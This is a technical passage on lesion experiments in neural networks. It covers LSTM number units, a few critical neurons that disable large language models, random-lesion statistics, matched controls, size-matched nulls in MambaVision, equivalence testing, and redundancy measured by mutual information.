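Plotting each item's margin instead of its accuracy removes much of this ambiguity. In a language model, the margin could be the logit difference. It fell evenly in the "is" and "are" example because every unit contributed the same amount. If one unit carries the information, the margin falls in a single step when that unit is silenced. In real networks, later layers and normalisation bend the straight line, so the two patterns will be harder to tell apart than in the toy codes.

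### Number and gender units in LSTM language models

Before transformers became standard, many language models were LSTMs, recurrent networks whose units have memory cells. Gates control when each cell takes in a new value, how long it keeps it and when it passes it on. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) silenced the 1,300 units of an LSTM one at a time and tested the model on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy", where the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer.

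Silencing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% when the subject was plural and the noun between it and the verb was singular. Silencing unit 988 lowered it from 87.2% to 54.2% in the reverse case. Guessing gives 50%, and no other unit had a comparable effect. The gates showed that unit 776 stores a value when the model reads a plural subject, then largely blocks new input and keeps the value while the model reads other nouns, until the verb is due.

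In simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", silencing either unit made little difference, because other units encode number too. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of them, which track the number of the most recent noun and so become misleading when another noun comes between subject and verb. Silencing these ten together harmed performance on the easier sentences significantly more than random lesions of the same size. The network therefore had a localised encoding of number for long distances and a more distributed one for short distances. The test sentences determine which encoding a lesion experiment detects. On a set of natural sentences, silencing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but silencing unit 988 had no large effect.

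A single network might concentrate an ability in a few units by accident, so Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested 20 Italian models that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked the 1,300 units of each model by the damage from silencing them singly, then silenced the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, the average score fell to chance after two units were silenced, and every model reached chance within three. Italian adjectives also agree with the noun in gender, and the models' ability to handle this was about as fragile. Silencing one unit caused a sharp drop, and after three the average scores for the two kinds of gender mismatch were 0.56 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

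With more units silenced, the score for plural subjects fell below chance because the models had lost the subject's number and defaulted to the singular. For these sentences, a score normalised with 50% as the floor would be negative. The same default makes singular subjects a poor test, since a model that always answers "singular" gets them right. The test set needs both kinds of subject, with their scores plotted separately.

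### Three neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports similar searches in 21 transformer language models, but for neurons that the whole model depends on. The method adds noise to the input, ranks the neurons by how much their activations change, and silences them from the top until perplexity has risen tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, silencing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000 and reduced the scores on seven benchmarks to zero. Silencing up to 1,000 random neurons in the same model raised perplexity only modestly.

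Perplexity stayed close to normal as the researchers silenced the first few neurons, then jumped by orders of magnitude. To find out why, they silenced every combination of the four critical neurons in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

| Critical neurons silenced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

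In the table, any single surviving neuron keeps the model working, as in the code with four copies. This contradicts their explanation of the jump, a tightly coupled circuit in which each neuron depends on the others, because losing any one neuron would break such a circuit, as in the code with several required units. A few large contributions summed against a threshold would also fit the table, and another of their experiments is evidence for a threshold. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, halving the output of the seven critical neurons raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but reducing it to 30% raised perplexity to 2,194.

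The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how sudden a collapse looks. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes two models that process images and text. In both, a score for how well the output matched the image first fell by about ten points, and then the model collapsed completely. One collapsed at step 5 of the sweep and the other at about step 1,200.

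In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a different method to find fragile sets, looking for neurons that stay strongly active across prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, silencing 90 such neurons reduced the scores on four benchmarks to zero, while silencing 90 random neurons lowered the general-knowledge score only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Guessing would score about 25% on that benchmark, which is multiple choice with four options, so a score of zero means that the model no longer produced usable answers. It doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. In Qwen3-8B, all four scores also fell to zero, although perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5.

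Random lesions were not always harmless either. Silencing 126 random neurons in Qwen3-8B lowered the score on one mathematics benchmark from 94.2% to 63.8%.

The lesion fractions in the two studies are not comparable, because the researchers count neurons differently. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* gives a rate that implies about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, whereas Ji and colleagues count 1,245,184 in Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size.

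### Why the loss of a few neurons ruins everything at once

Most of the critical neurons identified in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* are in the last step of a feed-forward layer, which outputs to the residual stream. They cluster in the first and last layers. Silencing neurons in the earlier steps of feed-forward layers did much less harm. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, silencing the ten top-ranked neurons in one of these earlier steps raised perplexity to 74, while silencing the four critical neurons raised it to more than a million.

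A likely explanation involves massive activations. These are values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal, and they appear in a few entries of the residual stream for only a few tokens, often just the first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks write the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The critical neurons also cluster near the start and end of the network.

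A massive activation makes a token's input to later layers nearly the same regardless of the text. Suppose the residual stream has 4,096 entries, one of which is 1,000 while the others are around 1 in size. The vector's length is about 1,002, compared with 64 without the large entry. After normalisation, the other entries are therefore about 16 times smaller than they would be without it, and the token's vector is almost constant. Sun and colleagues compare such tokens to built-in parameters of the model.

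A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so when the other tokens hold little information relevant to a head, it can place most of its attention on this constant token, which researchers call an attention sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that sinks consistently appear in the layers after massive activations begin. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows that in Llama-3-8B, removing what the feed-forward part of the first layer adds to the first token prevented sinks from forming at any depth. Losing a few entries of the stream can therefore change how heads throughout the network distribute their attention, on any text and any task.

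The evidence that the critical neurons are the ones carrying massive activations is indirect. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* leaves the connection with attention sinks to later work, but one of its results is consistent with this idea. Reversing the sign of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised perplexity to 26, while silencing them raised it to 3.9 million. If later layers used the sign as information, reversing it should do at least as much harm as silencing the neurons. Later layers apparently depend mostly on the value being large, and the sign does not affect the length of the residual stream vector.

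Ji and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. They replaced the activations of their 90 neurons with a fixed value, either the average over a response or the value at the first generated token, and the model still scored zero everywhere. They concluded that the model needs the exact value at each token. But a massive activation varies between tokens even though it is constant across texts, so using a single value for all tokens would destroy it too. Ji and colleagues also chose their neurons by a different criterion, and some of them may do something else.

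Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing how the model normalises its activations, without making it worse at modelling language. Language modelling therefore doesn't require the neurons that carry massive activations, although a network that has learned to rely on those activations does. Silencing these neurons is also poor evidence about where a network encodes grammar or arithmetic, because it disrupts both equally.

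### How often a random lesion misses the critical units

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* averaged ten random lesions, which were very unlikely to include any of the three critical neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model. A lesion of s random units out of n misses all m critical units with a probability of about (1 − s/n)^m. The model has 1.1 billion neurons by the study's count, so only about one in 370,000 random lesions of 1,000 neurons would include at least one of the three, and fewer than one in 10¹⁸ would include all three.

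Copies make critical neurons even harder to detect with random lesions. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a random lesion has an even chance of including all four critical neurons only at f = 0.84. By then the loss of other units would already have ruined the model, so a random sweep could not reveal them.

For a single critical unit, R separate random lesions at fraction f all miss it with probability (1 − f)^R.

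| Lesion fraction f | One lesion misses the unit | Twenty lesions all miss it | Lesions needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.0001% | 5 |

If a function depends on a single unit, small random lesions barely lower the mean curve, even though some of them hit that unit. If losing the unit lowers the score by 40 points, the expected mean at f = 0.05 is only 2 points below the intact score, a difference easily lost in the error bars. Even the most localised code should therefore produce a random-lesion curve that starts nearly flat, so a flat start cannot rule out localised encoding.

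The spread and the worst runs are more informative. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* also reports 100 random lesions of 1,000 neurons in an earlier step of the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Perplexity averaged 112.8, with a standard deviation of 191.4, against 17.9 for the intact model. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so a standard deviation that large means that a minority of lesions caused most of the damage. For example, if there were only two outcomes and the milder one was a perplexity of 20, about a fifth of the lesions would have produced a perplexity of around 500. The researchers describe the result as moderate drift, but it could also mean that some lesions happened to include very important neurons.

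Experimenters looking for critical units can do better than random lesions by dividing the units into groups and silencing each group once, which tests every unit. For the LSTM's 1,300 units, 100 groups of 13 would take 100 lesions. Silencing the 13 members of the group whose loss does the most damage, one by one, would then identify the critical unit. Random lesions of 13 units would need 299 draws for a 95% chance of including that unit even once. Grouping still fails when copies of the same information fall into different groups, because each lesion then leaves at least one copy working.

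## Controls: is the damage due to what the module computes?

When silencing a module lowers a network's score, the network may have lost something the module computed, or it may be unable to tolerate any disturbance of that size at that place. In the earlier example with singular and plural nouns, zeroing a unit that carried no information about tense still destroyed the tense signal. Any other change that subtracted the same amount from the next unit's total would have done the same damage.

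Mean ablation avoided that damage, but it still changes what later layers receive, and some places in a network are fragile to almost any change. The handful of neurons whose loss can disable a whole language model are the extreme case. To tell whether damage comes from losing the module's computation or from this fragility, the experimenter needs a control that resembles the real lesion in as many other respects as possible.

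### Random lesions of the same size

The simplest control is to silence the same number of randomly chosen units. This rules out the possibility that losing any set of that many units would cause the same damage.

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, used this control on modules that they found by clustering. They trained a network on small pictures of clothing, removed 90% of its weights, and sorted the neurons into ten clusters with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. Most clusters spanned several layers, so they lesioned the part of a cluster within one layer at a time. A part counted as important if it met three criteria:

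- Lesioning it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.
- The drop was larger than the drop from each of 100 random lesions of the same number of neurons in the same layer.
- It contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons.

Nine of the 24 parts met all three criteria. The most damaging lesion removed about a quarter of the first layer and lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, while random lesions of that size lowered it by 0.37 points on average. Lesioning any of five other parts did more damage than each of its 100 random lesions but lowered accuracy by less than a point. For one of these parts, the drop was only 0.16 points, which was still more damage than the random lesions did because they slightly raised accuracy. Without the first criterion, that part would have counted as important.

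The random lesions probably did so little damage because the network had trained with 50% dropout, which makes it easy for a targeted lesion to do more damage than a random one.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to larger image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, with 19 random sets per cluster. They combined five kinds of network with four clustering methods. In all 20 combinations, the clusters ranked high among their random sets more often than chance would predict, though not always significantly. But in 13 of the 20, the typical cluster did less damage than the average random set. A clustering method can therefore find some important modules while most of its modules are ordinary, so each module needs its own test.

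### How many random lesions a test needs

If b out of R random lesions do at least as much damage as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The smallest p-value that 19 random lesions can give is therefore 0.05. With 100 it is 0.0099, and with 1,000 it is 0.001. This limit matters when the experimenter tests many modules, because lesioning some of them will do more damage than their controls by chance. The Holm correction, a standard safeguard against this, requires the smallest of 16 p-values to be below 0.05/16 = 0.003125. Reaching that level takes at least 320 random lesions, so 100 are too few however large the real effect is.

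*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports a test of this size. The researchers compared each of 16 sets of neurons, one per construct, with 320 random sets. The smallest possible p-value was 1/321, or 0.003115, just under the limit. Early in training, two of the sets did more damage than every random set, and by the end eight did. All of these passed the correction.

A few of the random sets included neurons the model depended on heavily, and silencing those sets did far more damage than silencing the others. The spread of the random results therefore kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. Many studies express an effect as a number of standard deviations above the random mean, but here one such set could make the same effect look much smaller. Counting how many random lesions do less damage than the real one avoids this problem.

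### Syntactic units under two replacements

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025) also used random lesions as a control. It tested seven language models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, the researchers chose units by contrasting the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 500 pairs, set those units to zero, and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence in a new pair the higher probability. For comparison, they lesioned four random sets of units of the same size.

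| Share of units silenced | Accuracy lost, top-ranked units | Accuracy lost, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 1% | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| 5% | 15.17% | 12.72% |

Silencing the top-ranked 1% of units did about 4.5 times as much damage as silencing a random 1%. At 5%, the difference nearly disappeared, because silencing that many random units was already harmful. A small lesion is therefore a better test of whether these particular units matter.

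The models behind this average also differed widely. Silencing the top 1% of units lowered performance by 20.91% in Gemma and 12.72% in Mistral, but by only 3.9% on average in the other five. In DeepSeek the drop was 0.76%, smaller than the average drop from random lesions across all the models.

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the 1% lesion with mean ablation. Lesioning the top-ranked syntactic units lowered performance by 7.88%, and lesioning random units lowered it by 5.82%, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to 2. It shrank almost entirely because lesioning the random units did more damage than before, while the damage from the syntactic units hardly changed.

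The likely reason is an unusual choice of mean. The researchers set every lesioned unit to a single average, calculated over all units in all layers using only grammatical sentences, rather than to the unit's own average. In five of the models this number was within about 0.0001 of zero, so the lesion was practically the same as zeroing. In GPT-2 XL it was often well away from zero. The extra damage from random lesions totals about 29 points across the seven models, and most of it probably came from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, where the two methods' results differed most. A network-wide average can be far outside a particular unit's normal range, so setting random units to it inserts a false signal into each of them.

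The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the syntactic units are ordinary. But the appendix doesn't confirm the main result very well either, because it doesn't show how much of the original gap came from removing the units' constant output. A better check would fix each syntactic unit and each random unit at its own average over grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

The chosen units may also have larger activations than most, in which case zeroing them would disturb the network more than zeroing random units. Silencing units that the same procedure chooses when the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" are arbitrary could test this. The researchers ran the procedure with arbitrary labels, but only to check how consistently it chose units. The units chosen from two halves of the data overlapped by about 1%, compared with 63 to 95% for the real labels.

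Sometimes the gap between selected and random lesions is too large for these doubts to matter much. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, silencing five selected attention heads lowered the arithmetic score by 60.2%, while silencing five random heads changed it by less than 1% on average.

### The same layers and the same kind of component

Random units drawn from the whole network may come from places where a lesion does less harm. Suppose a model has 20 equally large layers. Silencing a unit in the last layer lowers performance by 0.1 points, and silencing a unit anywhere else lowers it by 0.01. Silencing a module of 100 units, all in the last layer, then lowers performance by 10 points. A random set of 100 has about five units in the last layer, and silencing it lowers performance by about 1.5 points, so the module seems about seven times as important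 as a random set. But silencing any other 100 units from the last layer would also lower performance by 10 points. A matched random lesion, which silences units drawn from the same layers and component types as the module, would show this.

Spreading the real lesion evenly over the network also keeps one fragile layer from dominating the result. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, did this with single weights in six language models. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients while the model trained further on English, Chinese and French. Then, in each component of each layer, they zeroed the 1% of weights that scored highest across the three languages.

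Cui and colleagues judged a model by how well its internal activations predicted human brain activity. They used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 60.32% on average. They also lesioned random weights, to separate the effect of losing these particular weights from the effect of losing weights in general.

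The main lesion almost destroyed the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model this damaged would probably be worse at predicting anything, including brain activity. Lesioning random weights matched by layer and component controls for this only if it does as much general damage.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their control does not fully rule out general damage. They suggest varying the share of weights removed, which would give a degradation curve for brain prediction, and comparing lesions of different weights that make the model equally bad at language. For example, the experimenter could remove random weights until perplexity rose to its level after the main lesion. If the randomly lesioned model still predicted brain activity better, general breakdown could not explain the difference.

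Matching by component also assumes that the lesion reaches the intended component. In a transformer, an attention layer joins its heads' outputs and mixes them with a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Zeroing a slice of the mixed output doesn't silence any particular head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared this mistake with the correct lesion, which zeroes a head's output before the mixing, in a model with 144 heads. On a copying task, the effects of the two lesions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

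Using the correct lesion, Huang chose the top five heads on one part of the data and tested them on the rest. Lesioning these heads did more damage than lesioning random heads, whether the random heads came from anywhere in the model or only from the same layers. The p-value was 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 control draws.

### Matching the size of the disturbance

Even within one layer, some units write much more to the residual stream than others. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control for this, using features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers measure the length of the vector that the target features add to the stream, then collect other features in random order until their combined vector has the same length, within a set tolerance.

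A control matched by size can require many more features than the lesion. If vectors point in unrelated directions, their combined length is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If five target features together add a vector of length 10, and other features each add a vector of length 1, matching that length takes about 100 random features. Controls matched by number and by size therefore test different explanations, and both are worth running.

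The result of a size-matched control can also depend on how size is measured. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports lesions of attention heads in Gemma 4 31B. Lesioning one head did 2.8 times as much damage as lesioning control heads with similarly large activations. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the control heads instead had similarly large output weights, which determine how strongly a head's activations affect the residual stream. Most of this head's apparent importance could therefore come from its large output weights. But across the 32 heads in that layer, a statistical model that combined output weight size with three other properties explained only 15% of the variation in damage, so large output weights are not a general explanation.

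### Size-matched nulls

All of these controls silence other units, which inevitably differ from the module in some respects. A size-matched null avoids this problem by disturbing the network at the same place and by the same amount, but with the pattern scrambled. Kousar and Zia (2026) developed this control for image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*.

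MambaVision combines attention mixers with Mamba mixers, which scan an image's patches in sequence and carry information forward. In each stage with both types, all the Mamba mixers come before the attention mixers. If lesioning attention mixers does more damage, the cause could be what they compute or where they are.

For each mixer, which they call a block, Kousar and Zia proceeded as follows:

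1. Replace the block's output x with its average x̄. This is ordinary mean ablation, and it changes the residual stream by Δ = x̄ − x.
2. Restore the block, and add Δ to the stream with its entries in shuffled order. Use the same shuffle for every image.
3. Repeat step 2 with ten different shuffles and average the accuracies.
4. As a second null, keep every entry of Δ in its place but flip the signs of a random half of them or so.

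If Δ is (3, −1, 0, 2), a shuffled version might be (0, 2, 3, −1), and a sign-flipped version might be (−3, −1, 0, −2). All three have a length of about 3.7, but only the first corresponds to losing what the block computed. The same method works for zeroing, with Δ = −x.

The content effect, C, is the part of the damage that the null does not reproduce:

C = accuracy with the null − accuracy with the real lesion

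The smallest model, MambaVision-T, classifies 82.19% of 50,000 test images correctly. Lesioning its last attention mixer lowers this to 81.958%, and the shuffled null, a scrambled disturbance of the same size, lowers it to 82.148%. The difference is C = 82.148 − 81.958 = +0.190 points. A positive C means the real lesion does more damage than the shuffled null.

Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two classifiers that use attention without Mamba. Swin-T reduces the resolution in stages, as MambaVision does, while DeiT-Small keeps it constant. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

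| Block | Damage, real lesion | Damage, shuffled null | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, first attention mixer | 1.132 | 1.295 | −0.163 |
| MambaVision-T, last attention mixer | 0.232 | 0.042 | +0.190 |
| DeiT-Small, first layer | 1.356 | 10.105 | −8.749 |
| DeiT-Small, second layer | 9.658 | 5.436 | +4.222 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.924 | 0.917 | +1.007 |
| Swin-T, last block | 0.806 | 2.056 | −1.250 |

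Disturbing the first attention mixer in MambaVision-T does more damage than disturbing any of the other 11 blocks, but scrambled disturbances, used as nulls, do at least as much damage there. Without the nulls, a researcher would conclude that this mixer is the most important block. Across the 12 blocks, real and null damage had a rank correlation of 0.83, and only the last attention mixer had a significant content effect after correction for multiple tests.

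In the other two classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, content effects were significant in seven of 12 layers and eight of 12 blocks, respectively. The test can therefore detect a content effect when there is one, which matters for interpreting the MambaVision results.

In MambaVision, the damage depends mostly on how sensitive the network is to a disturbance at the lesioned location. Lesioning either of two blocks causes a disturbance of about the same size relative to the residual stream, but lesioning one, an attention mixer, lowers performance by 0.58 points, while lesioning the other, a Mamba mixer, lowers it by 0.08. The null controls show the same pattern. Because the two kinds of mixer are always at different depths, the experiment can't show whether the difference in sensitivity is due to mixer type or depth.

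Content effects are also small in MambaVision because single lesions hardly harm it. The average damage per block is 0.34 points in MambaVision-T, 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Kousar and Zia therefore calculated a content share, the typical size of the content effects divided by the typical size of the damage, with a correction for sampling noise. A share of 0 means the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and a share of 1 means the content effects are as large as the damage. The share was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. Relative to the damage, content effects are thus about as large in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T, and the two models differ mainly in how little MambaVision-T loses when one block is missing. Removing whole groups of its blocks does much more harm.

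The result also depends on the test images. When Kousar and Zia added noise to the images, the content effect of the first Mamba mixer rose from +0.08 to +4.07 points. Lesioning this block and testing only on clean images would have suggested that the network hardly depends on what the block computes.

### Accuracy, confidence and rank

Almost every block of MambaVision-T differed significantly from its null in log-probability, by up to about 0.1. Accuracy and log-probability sometimes gave opposite results. For the last attention mixer, the real lesion reduced accuracy more than the null did, but the null reduced log-probability more.

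To find out why, Kousar and Zia looked at the rank of the right class among the 1,000 classes. Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number changes its confidence and therefore the log-probability, but not the rank. They averaged log(1 + rank), where the top class has rank 0. For the first attention mixer, this average rose by 0.0238 after the real lesion, 0.0235 after shuffling and 0.0229 after sign flips. Averaged over the blocks, the difference between real and null damage was close to zero. The lesions therefore changed the model's confidence in ways that depended on the block, but affected the order of the classes about as much as scrambled disturbances did.

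An experimenter who used only log-probability would have found content effects nearly everywhere in this model. Those effects would have supported a claim about the model's confidence, but they would have been misleading as evidence about its ability to recognise objects.

### Is the null itself unnatural?

Shuffling can put a large value in a channel that is normally close to zero, which may disrupt later layers. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null did more than seven times as much damage as the real lesion. If the nulls also did extra damage in MambaVision, that damage could have hidden real content effects.

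Kousar and Zia reply with two further tests. One is the sign-flip null, which can't create this problem because it leaves every value in its own channel. In MambaVision-T, its damage closely followed that of the shuffled null (rank correlation of 0.91 across blocks), and the average content effect was again close to zero (−0.005 points, compared with −0.016 for shuffling). The sign-flip null is a weaker control, though, because about half its entries match those in the real lesion, which would itself reduce the measured content effect.

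The other test was resample ablation, which replaces a block's outputs with its outputs on other images. It ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did (correlation 0.96). It did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven blocks and less in none. Kousar and Zia expected this, because the difference between two random outputs is typically √2 times as large as the difference between one output and the average. For the same reason, resampling can't show that real and null damage are equal. It only supports the conclusion that some places are more fragile than others.

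Together, these tests make it unlikely that harsh shuffling explains the result in MambaVision-T. The negative content effects in the other classifiers are harder to interpret, because they might mean that later layers tolerate the loss of a block's real output unusually well, or just that shuffling is harsh there. The positive effects, such as the 4.2 points in the second layer of DeiT-Small, are better evidence that a block's computation matters, since overly harsh shuffling would have made them smaller.

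Even a positive content effect has limited meaning, because the null matches the size and location of the disturbance but not its direction. If later layers are especially sensitive to the direction in which the real lesion pushes the stream, the extra damage counts as a content effect, whatever the reason for the sensitivity.

Nulls also need several draws and block averages that suit the test images. The estimated content effect of Swin-T's first block was +1.65 points with one shuffle but only +0.32 with ten. In a test of MambaVision-T with larger images, the mean content effect was +0.23 points when Kousar and Zia calculated the block averages from images of that size. It fell to about zero when they reused averages from smaller images, because the mismatch made both the real lesion and the null unnatural.

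### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

Eleven of the 12 blocks in MambaVision-T did not differ significantly from their nulls, but this alone would not show that the blocks match their nulls, because few differences are significant in a small experiment. With 50,000 images, the 95% interval for the content effect of the first attention mixer extends about 0.15 points in each direction. With 1,000 images it would extend about 1.1 points, so the experiment could easily miss an effect as large as that of Swin-T's fourth block.

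Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often conclude from a non-significant result that an effect is absent. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. A test can, however, show that the difference is too small to matter. The standard method is two one-sided tests, which *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains in simple steps. The researcher first chooses a margin, X, below which a difference would be negligible. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference above +X, and the other checks whether they rule out one below −X. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the two conditions count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −X and +X.

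Kousar and Zia chose an equivalence margin of ±0.10 points. For the average content effect in MambaVision-T, the estimate was −0.016, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.018, which puts the estimate about 4.6 standard errors from the lower margin and 6.4 from the upper one. Equivalence required at least 1.645 from each. On average, real and null damage in this model are equivalent within this margin.

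A difference can also be statistically significant but negligible. In MambaVision-B, a larger version, the average content effect was +0.037 points, with a 90% interval from +0.016 to +0.058. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is probably real, but it lies well within the margin, so the effect is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

However, an average can hide effects in opposite directions. In Swin-T, the average content effect was only +0.07 points, with an interval that extended to +0.12, just beyond the equivalence margin. But single blocks had content effects of more than a point, some positive and some negative. Reports of an equivalence test on an average should therefore include the results for each block.

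The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, so the experimenter should choose it before seeing the main results. Kousar and Zia set theirs after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the runs with ten, basing it partly on how much the null varied. For a single block, the most and least damaging of the ten shuffles typically differed by 0.17 points, so a content effect below 0.10 is smaller than the difference between two equally valid nulls.

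But a fixed margin is easier to meet in a network that loses little. MambaVision-T loses only 0.08 points when one block is lesioned, so it would meet the margin even if all of that damage came from lost content. Kousar and Zia therefore added a relative test, which requires the content share to be reliably below 0.5. MambaVision-T, MambaVision-B and Swin-T passed, while DeiT-Small and the medium-sized MambaVision-S did not. Kousar and Zia chose this second limit after the main analysis, in response to reviewers, and call the result descriptive.

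The same reasoning applies to the claim that a module is not necessary. Suppose complete silencing lowers accuracy by 1 point and the tolerance is 5 points. If the standard error is 3 points, the 90% interval for the loss runs from −3.9 to +5.9. The drop is not significant, but the true loss could exceed the tolerance, so the experimenter cannot yet conclude whether the network needs the module. With a standard error of 1 point, the interval would end at 2.6, below the tolerance, and the experimenter could conclude that the module is not necessary for this task.

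## Why a module that matters can show little damage

A module can contribute to every output of a network without being necessary. Silencing it measures how well the network performs without it, which may differ greatly from how much the module contributes when the network is intact. The damage can be small because other units carry the same information, because later units compensate for the loss, because many units involved in the same computation fall outside the module, or because the lesion's effect depends on which other units are silenced. The degradation curve can be equally flat in all these cases, so the experimenter needs further lesions to tell them apart.

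### Information that other units also supply

Suppose two units, X₁ and X₂, both output 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, in a test set with equal numbers of each. The mutual information I(X₁; Y) measures, in bits, how much X₁ reveals about the subject's number, Y, where 1 bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Here I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y) are both 1 bit. Together the units still provide only 1 bit, because their outputs are always the same.

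A lesion of X₁ therefore removes nothing that X₂ does not also supply. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, measure the information that only unit i supplies:

I(Xᵢ; Y | X₋ᵢ) = I(all units; Y) − I(all units except i; Y)

X₋ᵢ stands for every unit except unit i. For either of our two copies, the result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so neither appears necessary, although the pair carries all of the network's information about number. Gutknecht and colleagues add up this quantity over all units, divide by the total information, and call the result the average degree of vulnerability. It is the number of units without which a typical piece of information cannot be recovered.

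| How two units encode number | Bits from X₁ alone | Bits that only X₁ supplies | Average vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold a copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only X₁ holds it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plural when exactly one unit outputs 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the information can't be read from either unit alone, but losing either one destroys it. Lesioning one unit at a time would therefore show that both matter, even though a probe trained on either unit alone would detect nothing. If the two units are copies, a probe could read the information from either one, but lesioning only one would cause no damage.

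To test whether the measure predicts damage, Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of five neurons each, and zeroed those neurons one at a time. Accuracy fell more when the silenced neuron supplied more information that no other neuron did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 overall and between 0.47 and 0.83 within single layers. They then trained more networks while silencing one random neuron in a layer at every step. This cut the layer's vulnerability by a factor of about 100 and left the accuracy of the intact network almost unchanged. Losing one neuron now reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9% before. The layer as a whole was still indispensable, because everything the later layers receive passes through its five neurons.

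The measure gives only a lower bound on the damage. It describes what an ideal decoder could still recover from the remaining units, but the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights, so redundant information protects the network only if those layers can use it. If the next unit outputs "plural" only when X₁ + X₂ exceeds 1.5, silencing X₁ leaves a total of at most 1. The network then always outputs "singular", and accuracy falls to 50% even though X₂ still carries the full bit.

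Vulnerability also becomes uninformative in large layers. In a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces, with up to 2,048 units per layer, vulnerability was practically zero in every layer when the narrowest one had 128 units. This is almost unavoidable because, with so many units, nearly every picture still produces its own pattern of activations when one unit is missing.

What redundancy does to a degradation curve depends on where the copies are. If they are all inside the module, the curve may start flat, but it falls by the time f reaches 1. If one copy is outside, the curve can stay flat to the end. The test is to silence the module together with the suspected backup and calculate the interaction:

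interaction = damage from both − damage from the first alone − damage from the second alone

If silencing two perfect copies together lowers the score by 40 points and silencing either one alone lowers it by 0, their interaction is 40 − 0 − 0 = 40. Gong and colleagues look for backup candidates by silencing the main components, then measuring which of the others now cause more damage when silenced.

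Keeping a module and silencing the units around it can also reveal a contribution that redundancy hides. The six neurons that lead a language model to write a vowel after "an" partly substitute for one another, so removing one of them may do little damage. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* kept these six neurons, along with four that are always active, and removed all other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers. This largely preserved the prediction, with a median KL divergence of 0.053.

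### Groups that lose more than the sum of their parts

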